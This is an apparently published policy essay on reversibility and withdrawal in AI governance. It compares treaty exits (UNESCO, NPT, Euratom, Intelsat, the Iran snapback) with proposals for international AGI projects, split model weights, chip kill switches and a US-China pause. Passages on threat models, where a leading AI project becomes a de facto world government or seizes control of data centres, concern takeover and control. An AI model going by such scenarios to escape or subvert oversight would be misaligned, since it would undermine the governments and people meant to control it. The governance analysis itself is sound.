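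Governments can still use lighter forms of control than ownership on large AI companies. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline took effect within hours, despite Anthropic's size. American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, when it dominated the country's oil refining, and AT&T agreed to its own break-up in 1982. Large companies are also easier to find and inspect than small ones. Growth mainly makes government ownership more expensive, and it may make reporting duties and reviews easier to justify.

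A company far enough ahead of everyone else would be an exception. The lock-in argument applies to anyone who controls sufficiently advanced AI, including a chief executive. A government might have every legal power it needs over such a company and still be unable to enforce an order, because the company would have better cyber defences and strategic advice than the state. Forethought's remedies for that case, such as making the leading company sell slightly weaker models to its rivals, only work if the government imposes them while it is still stronger than the company.

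## Can a state leave international oversight after it has joined?

Joining international oversight, unlike nationalizing AI companies, makes a government answerable to other countries. How easily it can leave depends on what it gave them when it joined. It may have promised to pay dues, share information or refrain from something. It may have given outsiders the right to enter its territory and carry out inspections. Or it may have given up custody of the assets themselves, as the American Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 would have had countries do with their uranium.

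A state that has only made a promise can leave by no longer keeping it. A state that sends inspectors home keeps its plants but gives others reason to suspect what it is doing in them. A state that has given up custody of an asset must either leave without it or seize it. Leaving should therefore be easiest for a state that has only made promises, harder for one under inspection, and hardest for one that has given up custody. Past cases mostly fit this order, but a state's trade and the physical location of the assets can matter more than the wording of a treaty.

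### Three exits from UNESCO

The United States has twice left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and will leave again on December 31, 2026. A member only has to send a letter to leave. Its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following calendar year, and until then it must meet its financial obligations.

President Reagan's government gave notice on December 28, 1983, that it would leave UNESCO, complaining of politicised programmes and loose budgets, and left a year later. *UNESCO Membership* (McHugh, 2003) shows that the United States gave up little by leaving. It kept an observer mission in Paris and still took part in some programmes voluntarily. When it rejoined on October 1, 2003, the government asked Congress for $71.4 million, almost all of it ordinary dues for the next fifteen months and only $5.5 million a one-time payment into a reserve fund. Nine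 days after it rejoined, the other members elected the United States to the Executive Board.

The second return was much more expensive because the United States had spent years as a member without paying its dues. Leaving did not add to the debt, since a country that has left owes no new dues. UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, and two American laws from the 1990s forbid funding UN bodies that admit Palestine as a member. The United States stopped paying about $80 million a year, lost its vote in the General Conference in 2013, and owed more than $550 million when it announced its second withdrawal in October 2017, according to *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (Blanchfield, 2017). It rejoined in July 2023 with a debt of $619 million, which the Biden administration planned to pay off through yearly requests of about $150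 million, PBS News reported.

The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee protested in the *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023) that the State Department and UNESCO had promised that the United States would not have to pay the full amount.

The United States regained full membership of UNESCO both times it rejoined, but its influence over the agency shrank, and money could not restore it. The Art Newspaper (2023) reported that China had raised its contributions to about $65 million and become the largest contributor. A Chinese diplomat, Xing Qu, had become deputy director-general in March 2018, before the US withdrawal took effect. When Washington announced its third exit in July 2025, UNESCO's head, Audrey Azoulay, said that the agency had prepared for it and that American money now made up 8% of the budget (UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its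 educational and cultural agency* (2025)). The American share was once 22%, but that was a share of compulsory dues, so the real fall is probably smaller than it looks.

### North Korea and the three-month clause

Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and members without nuclear weapons have to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants. Article X lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The withdrawing member must explain those events to the other members and to the UN Security Council, but nobody rules on whether they justify leaving.

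North Korea is the only country to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1993 the IAEA invoked its right to a special inspection of sites that North Korea had closed to it. North Korea refused and, on March 12, announced that it would leave the treaty (IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*). The Security Council could have ordered it to stay, but China opposed anything binding (Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*), so the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect.

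North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994. According to NTI, the agency considered the inspection agreement still binding, while North Korea claimed a special position and no longer felt obliged to let inspectors do their work. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. On January 10, 2003, it declared that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect at once (Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). Bunn and Timerbaev explain that North Korea reasoned it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

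If the three months ran from January instead, North Korea's withdrawal would have taken effect on April 10. American officials tried to get a Security Council statement by then, but China and Russia blocked it, and North Korea's exact status remained unclear (Acronym Institute). In May 2026 North Korea's UN envoy repeated that the treaty did not bind the country (AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026)).

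North Korea suffered little from the withdrawal itself. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea kept its reactor, its used fuel and its staff, because all of them had been on its territory throughout. The treaty did give other countries a warning, because the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement in April 1993, more than thirteen years before the test.

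### Britain's exit from Euratom

Britain also left Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which inspects civil nuclear sites across the European Union (EU). It gave notice in March 2017, together with its notice to leave the EU, and had to spend nearly four years building a substitute before Euratom's rules stopped applying there at the end of 2020.

Before Britain left Euratom, Parliament passed a Nuclear Safeguards Act and gave the inspections to the national nuclear regulator, which had to recruit and train inspectors and build a computer system for tracking material. Officials first estimated the set-up cost at around £10 million. The regulator told members of Parliament in 2017 that it could not match Euratom's standard by March 2019, the original leaving date, and would at first aim only for the international minimum. Britain also signed new agreements with the IAEA, the United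 States, Canada and Australia in 2018, and one with Euratom in December 2020.

When Britain left Euratom, it had to arrange replacement inspections because it buys and sells nuclear fuel, equipment and services, and its suppliers insist on inspection. North Korea arranged none when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that leaves an inspection system loses mostly what other countries then withhold, so a state that already trades with almost nobody loses little.

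Britain's departure from Euratom also tested a weak form of custody, in which an international body owns nuclear material but does not hold it. By treaty, Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil plants, while the operators have the right to use them. Britain had one of the world's largest stocks of civil plutonium when it left. Because the plutonium was already in Britain, Euratom's ownership gave it nothing to withhold. The withdrawal agreement transferred the title to Britain, which also paid for the inspection equipment that Euratom left behind.

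Britain lost its place in shared research. It had taken part in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, through Euratom. In 2023 it decided not to rejoin Euratom's research programme and promised up to £650 million for its own fusion work instead.

### Intelsat, whose members shared the satellites

Intelsat is a much better example of custody. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data. They could own the ground stations in their own countries, but Intelsat owned the satellites.

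A state that left Intelsat, the international satellite network, could get money back and keep its ground station and what it had learned, but it could not take a satellite. In the early years it also had no other worldwide system to join. In 1971 the Soviet Union started a rival, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

Members who disliked the arrangement bargained for better terms. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the 1964 agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. In return, it accepted that these agreements would be temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited every country to 40% of the votes. Under them, the American company that ran the system gave up its role by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate systems.

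Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran a shared satellite system, kept its members for decades because it controlled the satellites, but only while they had no comparable alternative. Regional satellites began competing with it in the 1980s, and in the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over its ordinary telephone traffic. Rich countries stopped supporting it, and in 2001 the members turned it into a private company. A small intergovernmental office remained to check that the company still served poorer countries. The company later went through bankruptcy, and the Luxembourg operator SES took it over in 2025, so governments that wanted their shared system back would have to buy it.

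### How often states leave, and how often organisations die

In *Hello, goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 departures from 493 international organisations between 1945 and 2014, or roughly three a year among thousands of memberships. States were more likely to leave when their interests had drifted away from those of the other members, or when other important members had left. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, and Britain left a year later. When the United States left again in 2018, Israel left on the same day. Rising nationalism did not explain departures well.

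That record may be a poor guide to the present. In January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international organisations at once. Many of the 66 are UN offices or programmes without formal membership, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 200. In September the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000 (ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026)).

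International organisations often die or become inactive. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of the organisations that governments had created since 1815 no longer existed. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classed about half of international economic organisations as alive, 38% as zombies, which still exist but do very little, and 10% as dead. A state can therefore neglect an organisation instead of leaving it. The United States cut off most of its funding for UNESCO in 2011, seven years before it left.

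### AI oversight as it stands

The UN's bodies on AI depend on weak promises. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and write reports that summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. Governments and others discuss the reports at the Dialogue. The Assembly set its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a laboratory, demand data or forbid anything.

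The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two of the experts were American scientists. They sit as individuals, so the United States cannot recall them, but it has lost almost nothing by rejecting the panel.

Ten members launched a network of national AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They run joint tests of models and compare methods. An institute that left would keep its staff, tests and agreements with companies, but would lose some of the convenience of working together.

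The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and test their models itself. To withdraw from the AI Act, a member state would have to leave the whole EU, as Britain did, which makes the Act much harder to abandon than a treaty covering only AI would be.

### Two plans that would hold something

Some researchers want an international body to control AI systems. Forethought's January 2026 research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat. Nine founding countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would build AGI together and agree to bar anyone in their countries from training the largest models without the project's permission.

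The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. The institute's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

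| | Forethought | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips sit | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | In monitored sites, normally in the owner's own country |
| Who holds the weights | Each founder holds an encrypted part, and six of the nine must agree to unlock them | The developer, though a technical body can demand copies of newly trained models above a set size |
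| Notice before leaving | The draft has no withdrawal clause | 12 months |
| What a leaver gives up | The draft does not settle this | All its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

#### The joint project

The joint project would own its models, so a departing member would have no claim to them. A small country could still leave without losing much. New Zealand, for example, would lose its vote and its guaranteed right to buy advanced chips, but if it stayed out of large training runs, it would still count as a country "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits and access to some models.

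Splitting the weights gives small founders the power to make a model unusable by leaving. If unlocking the model took six parts and four founders left with theirs, the other five would be unable to use it. The remaining members could prevent this only by dividing the weights again before the fourth founder left.

Under the draft in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States would be the hardest member to keep from leaving. It would have 52% of the votes, so the others could never outvote it, and half of the project's computing power would be on its soil. If the developer were an American company, most of the engineers would probably be there too. The draft would give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that disable the data centres. According to a note to the text, the United States might refuse this, and each founding member could instead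 own a share of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

Both safeguards depend on technology that may not be ready. Ansari places hardware-based enforcement among the least mature mechanisms that treaties would need. Splitting the weights also protects a stored model better than a running one, because the data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A government that seized the data centre while the model was running might get the weights without anyone's permission, unless the chips kept them secret or another founder used the switch in time.

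#### The agreement to stop

The second draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Within 120 days, owners would have to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a declared, monitored site. They could still use the chips there for permitted work, such as running existing models.

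The draft's withdrawal article uses wording from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", but adds far stricter conditions. During its twelve months of notice, the departing state would have to hand its large clusters and chipmaking machines to the coalition or make them permanently unusable. If it later seemed to be working towards superintelligence, it could still face "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes. Except in emergencies, other countries would have to try milder measures first, such as sanctions. Scher and colleagues found no precedent for such demanding conditions in earlier treaties.

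A departing state that obeyed would keep its researchers, its small groups of chips and the models it already had. A state that had just decided its supreme interests were in danger might not obey, and its chips would still be on its own territory. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's limit, but a single site with 100,000 could reach it in under three hours at full speed, or in about a working day at a third of that speed. Passing the limit is a long way from building superintelligence, but a year's notice would give no protection if the state seized its data centres on the first day. North Korea expelled its inspectors before it announced that it was leaving.

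Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and cite North Korea. They discuss stronger barriers that the coalition could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Each would go beyond monitoring and give other countries some control over a state's chips. They left these out to keep the draft to minimal measures, and it is already hard to picture either superpower agreeing to give up its chips if it leaves.

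The terms would bind smaller countries more tightly. Amendments need only the consent of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so they could change the rules for a country like France or Brazil after it had joined. Leaving would not free such a country from the limits, because countries that never joined would also be subject to Protective Actions. Every party has the right to withdraw, but only a state strong enough to resist the United States and China could use that right to escape the limits.

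### An authority nobody can leave, or one that everybody does

One danger is that an international project becomes too powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI began improving itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might gain such a lead in technology, industry and weapons that it became a world government in practice. It might later share its power, but only if it chose to. This argument is speculative and depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one place. The draft treaty's author has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks a milder acceleration is more likely than he did before.

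Some organisations have stopped members from leaving, usually by force. On November 1, 1956, Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance. Soviet troops, many of them already in the country, attacked Budapest on November 4 and overthrew the government. Albania formally left the same alliance in 1968 and was not invaded. It had no border with the Soviet Union, and Soviet forces had given up their naval base there in 1961. In an AI project, control of the data centres and the best models would be the equivalent of those troops.

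The opposite danger is that states will abandon any weaker arrangement as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The withdrawals from UNESCO and the 66 organisations support this concern, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence against it. Its terms make leaving easy, yet only one member has left in more than fifty years. Most of the others never wanted a bomb enough to give up the trade and reassurance that came with membership.

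The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's exit because one more small nuclear power did not make the other members' restraint pointless. An AI agreement could not rely on that. If the United States or China left a ban on superintelligence, the other would have little reason to stay. Abandonment is also a more immediate danger than states being unable to leave. Existing international bodies hold no AI chips or model weights, and no government has offered to put any in their custody. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, voted against the UN panel on AI.

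The terms would still have to guard against the more remote danger from the start, because members could not insist on new ones after the project had pulled ahead. Forethought's main protection is to make the arrangement temporary, as Intelsat's was. Its draft treaty would have members negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Renegotiating worked for Intelsat's other members in 1969 because their bargaining position had improved since 1964. With AGI, the other members' position could get worse. If the project gained a decisive lead in the first year, whoever controlled its data centres could enter the negotiations in the fifth year, or refuse to hold them, with nothing to fear from the other members.

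## Can a change be designed so that it can be undone, and should it be?

Governments that are unsure about a change can design it so that it can be undone. Intelsat's founders did this in 1964 by making their first agreements temporary. Four methods are common, and the 2015 deal over Iran's nuclear programme used all of them.

| Device | How it works | In the Iran deal |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A rule ends on a set date unless someone renews it | The first limits on enrichment would lapse from January 2026 |
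| Snapback | Earlier restrictions return quickly if a party breaks its promise | A participant could bring back United Nations (UN) sanctions |
| Staged steps | Each side takes its next step only after a test of the last one | Sanctions relief waited until inspectors had checked Iran's first cuts |
| Retained capacity | A party keeps the means to resume what it has stopped | Iran put spare enrichment machines into storage, and the United States waived its sanctions laws without repealing them |

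A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless the legislature renews it. Suppose, for illustration, that a divided legislature has only a 30% chance of passing an AI bill when one is needed. A bad rule without a sunset clause would then have a 70% chance of staying in force because the legislature failed to repeal it. With a sunset clause, the bad rule would expire, but a good rule would have a 70% chance of expiring too. A sunset clause therefore makes sense when legislators would rather risk losing a good rule than keeping a bad one.

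Snapback also changes what happens by default, but only after somebody complains. Staged steps limit how much anyone can lose at once, if the tests can reveal a problem and somebody has the power to stop. Retained capacity depends more on working equipment and trained people than on legal text, and it can fade unnoticed, as American readiness to test nuclear weapons did.

### The Iran deal and its reversed veto

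Under its July 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials issued sanctions waivers that October, but these took effect only once inspectors had certified that Iran had completed its first nuclear tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement*. Iran took about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, out of service and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. The inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and the relief began.

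The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Under the Security Council's usual procedure, Russia or China could have vetoed that. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, got round the problem by changing the question that the Council would vote on. Security Council Report (2025), which tracks the Council's work, describes a process with two stages:

1. A participant that suspected "significant non-performance" took its complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it.
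2. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.

Unless the Council adopted that resolution, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 would apply again, so any one permanent member could bring the sanctions back with a veto. Normally, all five would have had to agree to reimpose them, as Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned that other countries could use the precedent against the American veto. Sievers and Daws answer that all five permanent members had to accept the arrangement, and any of them could block another like it.

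The resolution was less clear about who could start the process. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. In a document circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), American officials argued that leaving had not affected the country's right to use it. Almost all the other members disagreed, and the Council took no action.

France, Germany and Britain, which had never left the nuclear deal, used the snapback procedure on August 28, 2025. They had little time, because the procedure would expire with the resolution on October 18. They offered to delay if Iran agreed to resume talks with the United States, meet its inspection obligations and deal with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. They later said Iran had not engaged seriously, while Iran's foreign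 minister said his country had made workable proposals.

On September 19 the resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations. It needed nine in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). On September 27 UN staff put the old sanctions back into force.

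The expiry date may have shortened the talks. A government whose threat has an end date must use it before then or lose it, even when more time might help. A snapback clause in an AI agreement should probably last at least as long as the promises it protects.

Russia and China maintain that nobody validly triggered snapback and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether to meet to discuss the sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The American representative complained that two members were blocking the sanctions committee's regular report. Russia and China had voted for all six original resolutions. Snapback restored the wording of those resolutions but not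 the agreement among the great powers that had helped to enforce them.

### What happened to the uranium

The deal's effect on Iran's nuclear capability had worn off long before the sanctions returned. American officials measured that capability by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time was two to three months before the deal and a year under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

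Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the American exit, then began to exceed them in July 2019. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By March 2022 an American official estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in as little as a week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The remaining work to make a bomb would have taken several months to a year, and American intelligence judged in 2025 that Iran was not building one.

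Officials also said a return to the deal would not have restored the full year. Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and it would have kept that knowledge after putting the machines back into storage.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began in February 2026. The IAEA estimates that Iran's stock includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that its enriched uranium was under the rubble. In November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for.

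Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing started. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). In 2010, when the Council last tightened the sanctions, inspectors regularly measured Iran's declared stock. Those sanctions are formally back in place, but inspectors now know less about the uranium than they did then.

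Snapback withdrew the sanctions relief the Council had granted, as its drafters intended, but it could not take back what Iran had produced or learned. It also gave Iran no remedy when the United States left the deal first, so Iran responded by expanding its uranium enrichment. A snapback clause for chip exports could likewise restore a licence requirement within a month, but it could not recover chips already delivered.

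### The end date that led to a permanent treaty

Critics of the Iran deal complained most that its end dates would let Iran wait out the limits. The end date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had the opposite effect.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons for ever under an untested system. As a compromise, members would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The clause gave them no option to end it.

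The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries wanted to extend the treaty for renewable fixed periods, because each renewal would be a chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. The United States and its allies wanted to make it permanent, and more than 100 countries, a majority, backed a proposal to do so. On May 11 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the other members got a stronger review process, a goal of finishing a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

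The UN adopted the test ban treaty on time, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons. Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Members cannot withhold renewal in protest, because they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

The end date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reassured countries that would not have accepted a permanent promise in 1968. By 1995, when the treaty's members made it permanent, most of those countries had organised their security and nuclear trade around it and had good reason to keep it. Permanence was also useful in itself, because a country that gives up the bomb wants to know that its neighbour will still be bound in thirty years. Legislators who accept an AI rule because it is temporary should expect the same pressures to keep it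 when it comes up for renewal.

### Light rules now and the capacity to regulate later

The lawyers Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should keep their choices on AI open by avoiding heavy regulation for now and spending freely on the ability to regulate later. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that governments will eventually have to oversee it. They add that building the capacity to do so takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late.

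In Winter and Bullock's plan, AI companies would report safety information to the government and publish their safety policies. The law would protect employees who report dangers. Governments would pay more for experts and could keep a reserve corps of private specialists for emergencies. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get a legal basis and more money. Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be small. Under the reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent an email every few months.

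They also recommend rules that are easy to adjust, including if-then rules, which take effect only after a specified event. As a warning, they cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system. An agency could have updated the threshold quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed to pass another bill.

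Winter and Bullock do not consider an end date sufficient if it is too far away. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, a period later cut to five. The Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to repeal the moratorium early or to replace the state laws with federal ones. Five years is also a long time in AI. A five-year rule adopted in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would only now be ending.

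#### Whether governments would abuse the capacity

The first objection is that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them, and Bullock (2026) admits that he can't rule out abuse. He and Winter therefore left broader emergency powers out of their plan, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be abusing the kind of power it might need in a real emergency. They prefer abilities such as testing models, which help a government protect people without making it much easier to threaten them.

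That distinction is useful but imprecise. In June 2026 the government took Fable 5 offline after learning of a report about its safeguards, so information can lead officials to use powers they already have. But better testers might have prevented the order by finding in time that weaker models could produce the same exploit. The case supports having more expertise, but only if officials wait for the experts' answer.

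Expertise can also disappear when the government changes. A reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of June 29, 2026, that lets the president dismiss at will the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry. A president with that power can quickly undo years of work building an agency's capacity.

Winter and Bullock also argue that almost any spending is worthwhile, because even a 5% chance of helping with such an important change would justify it. By the same reasoning, a 5% chance that the new capacity helps a government entrench itself would count just as heavily against the spending, so the argument cannot settle the matter without some estimate of both chances.

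#### Whether waiting keeps the choices open

The other objection is that light regulation is itself a choice, because some alternatives disappear while a government hires and trains its experts.

Winter and Bullock accept part of this, since it is their reason for building capacity early. They also want to protect weights from foreign spies, because the government can no longer delay a model's release once it has been stolen. But the government also loses that option when a company publishes the weights itself. A consistent version of their strategy would keep most rules light but set stricter ones for steps that nobody can undo. For example, it could require an outside test before a company publishes the weights of a highly capable model. That would burden some developers, which Winter and Bullock want to avoid, but it would keep more choices open than reporting alone.

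People who already think advanced AI needs strict limits will find even Bullock's plan too weak. He replies that it would still be better for them than the present situation. That is probably true if governments adopt it alongside stronger measures, but less likely if they adopt it in place of stronger ones.

### Why a way back can make a change possible

In disarmament, many governments see the ability to undo a change as a defect, though so far in this section it has looked like an advantage with some practical problems. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the principle of irreversibility in 2000 and again in 2010.

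Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, thinks they were wrong because insisting on irreversibility may discourage disarmament. In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he points out that after the Cold War the United States took thousands of warheads out of service but kept some of them intact in reserve. William Perry, the defence secretary, described this in 1994 as "hedging against an uncertain future". Ford argues that without the reserve the United States would have cut its deployed weapons much more slowly and perhaps stopped sooner.

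The claim can't be verified, but it is plausible, and it fits the bargain in which President Clinton promised to preserve the ability to test nuclear weapons. Ford is less convincing when he suggests that America's weak capacity to make new warheads has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals. The United States still has thousands of warheads, including those in reserve, and both rivals had other reasons to expand.

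Early plans for abolishing nuclear weapons also relied on countries being able to reverse course. The American Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would see it happen and could seize theirs, so no country would gain much by seizing plants first.

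The American proposal to the UN that June also said that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. Snapback addressed the same problem in 2015. The American plan failed partly because of its stages, since staged steps reassure the side that goes last much more than the side that goes first. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union, which had none, wanted the bombs banned first.

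In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell revived the idea of deterrence without weapons, in which each former nuclear power could rebuild its arsenal if another did. The economist Thomas Schelling later objected that every country would then keep plans for rapid rearmament and, in a crisis, feel pressure to move first. Governments still disagree about this. Wilton Park's report of a 2024 conference records that some states see the ability to rebuild as a deterrent that provides some security during disarmament, but notes that relying on it contradicts the aim of making nuclear weapons matter less.

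### Why an easy exit can make a promise worthless

Schelling had also made the best-known case for giving up one's own options. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he showed that a party can sometimes gain by making itself unable to back down, because others have little reason to believe a promise or threat that it could drop without consequence.

The Iran deal supports him. President Trump could leave it by announcement because it was a political commitment and the sanctions laws were still in place. Many large European banks had stayed away from Iran even while sanctions were eased, partly because they feared American sanctions would return. The ease of leaving also made the deal harder to revive. When the Biden administration tried, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American officials replied that they could not bind a successor.

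Ford's reserve warheads have a similar drawback. The ability to load them again reassured American generals in the 1990s, but it now worries Russian generals. Russia wanted both countries to destroy the warheads they removed, and it now complains that the United States could reload its own.

The invented payoffs for two racing states help show when each side of this argument is right. Keeping to a joint limit was worth 15 over five years, while breaking it was worth 17 if the rival took four years to respond but only 8 if it took one. Retained capacity deters cheating by shortening the response. A binding commitment can deter it even when the response is slow, by penalizing the state that cheats. If that state loses 3 by leaving, perhaps in confiscated chips, the 17 falls to 14, which is less than the 15 for keeping to the limit, so the limit holds again.

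Suppose instead that the first state to restart could keep its lead for all five years. Cheating would then yield 20, and the rival's ability to resume would not deter it. Only an exit cost of more than 5 would keep both states within the limit. Retaining the ability to resume is therefore enough when others can detect a breach early and catch up, but if the first mover might win outright, the parties need a commitment that is harder to leave.

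#### A pause

Nobody knows which of these cases advanced AI would be. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. China would make its own computing power similarly vulnerable to the United States. Either country could still break the agreement, but the other could disable the computing power that would make breaking it worthwhile.

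Forethought uses "dry tinder" to mean the compute overhang that would build up during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, AI might improve itself much faster than it would have without any deal. Forethought thinks this matters little to someone who already considers disaster almost certain, since a faster disaster is hardly worse. But a collapse could make things much worse in the eyes of someone who puts the danger at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent runaway progress. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* ranks a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

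*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains in detail how each government could disable the other's chips but has no real procedure for making decisions together. The Iran case suggests that this gap is serious, because the Security Council had a precise procedure for restoring sanctions and its members still disagree about whether it worked. Governments in a pause need a way to agree on what counts as a breach before they need a way to disable each other's chips.

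#### Chips in a few places

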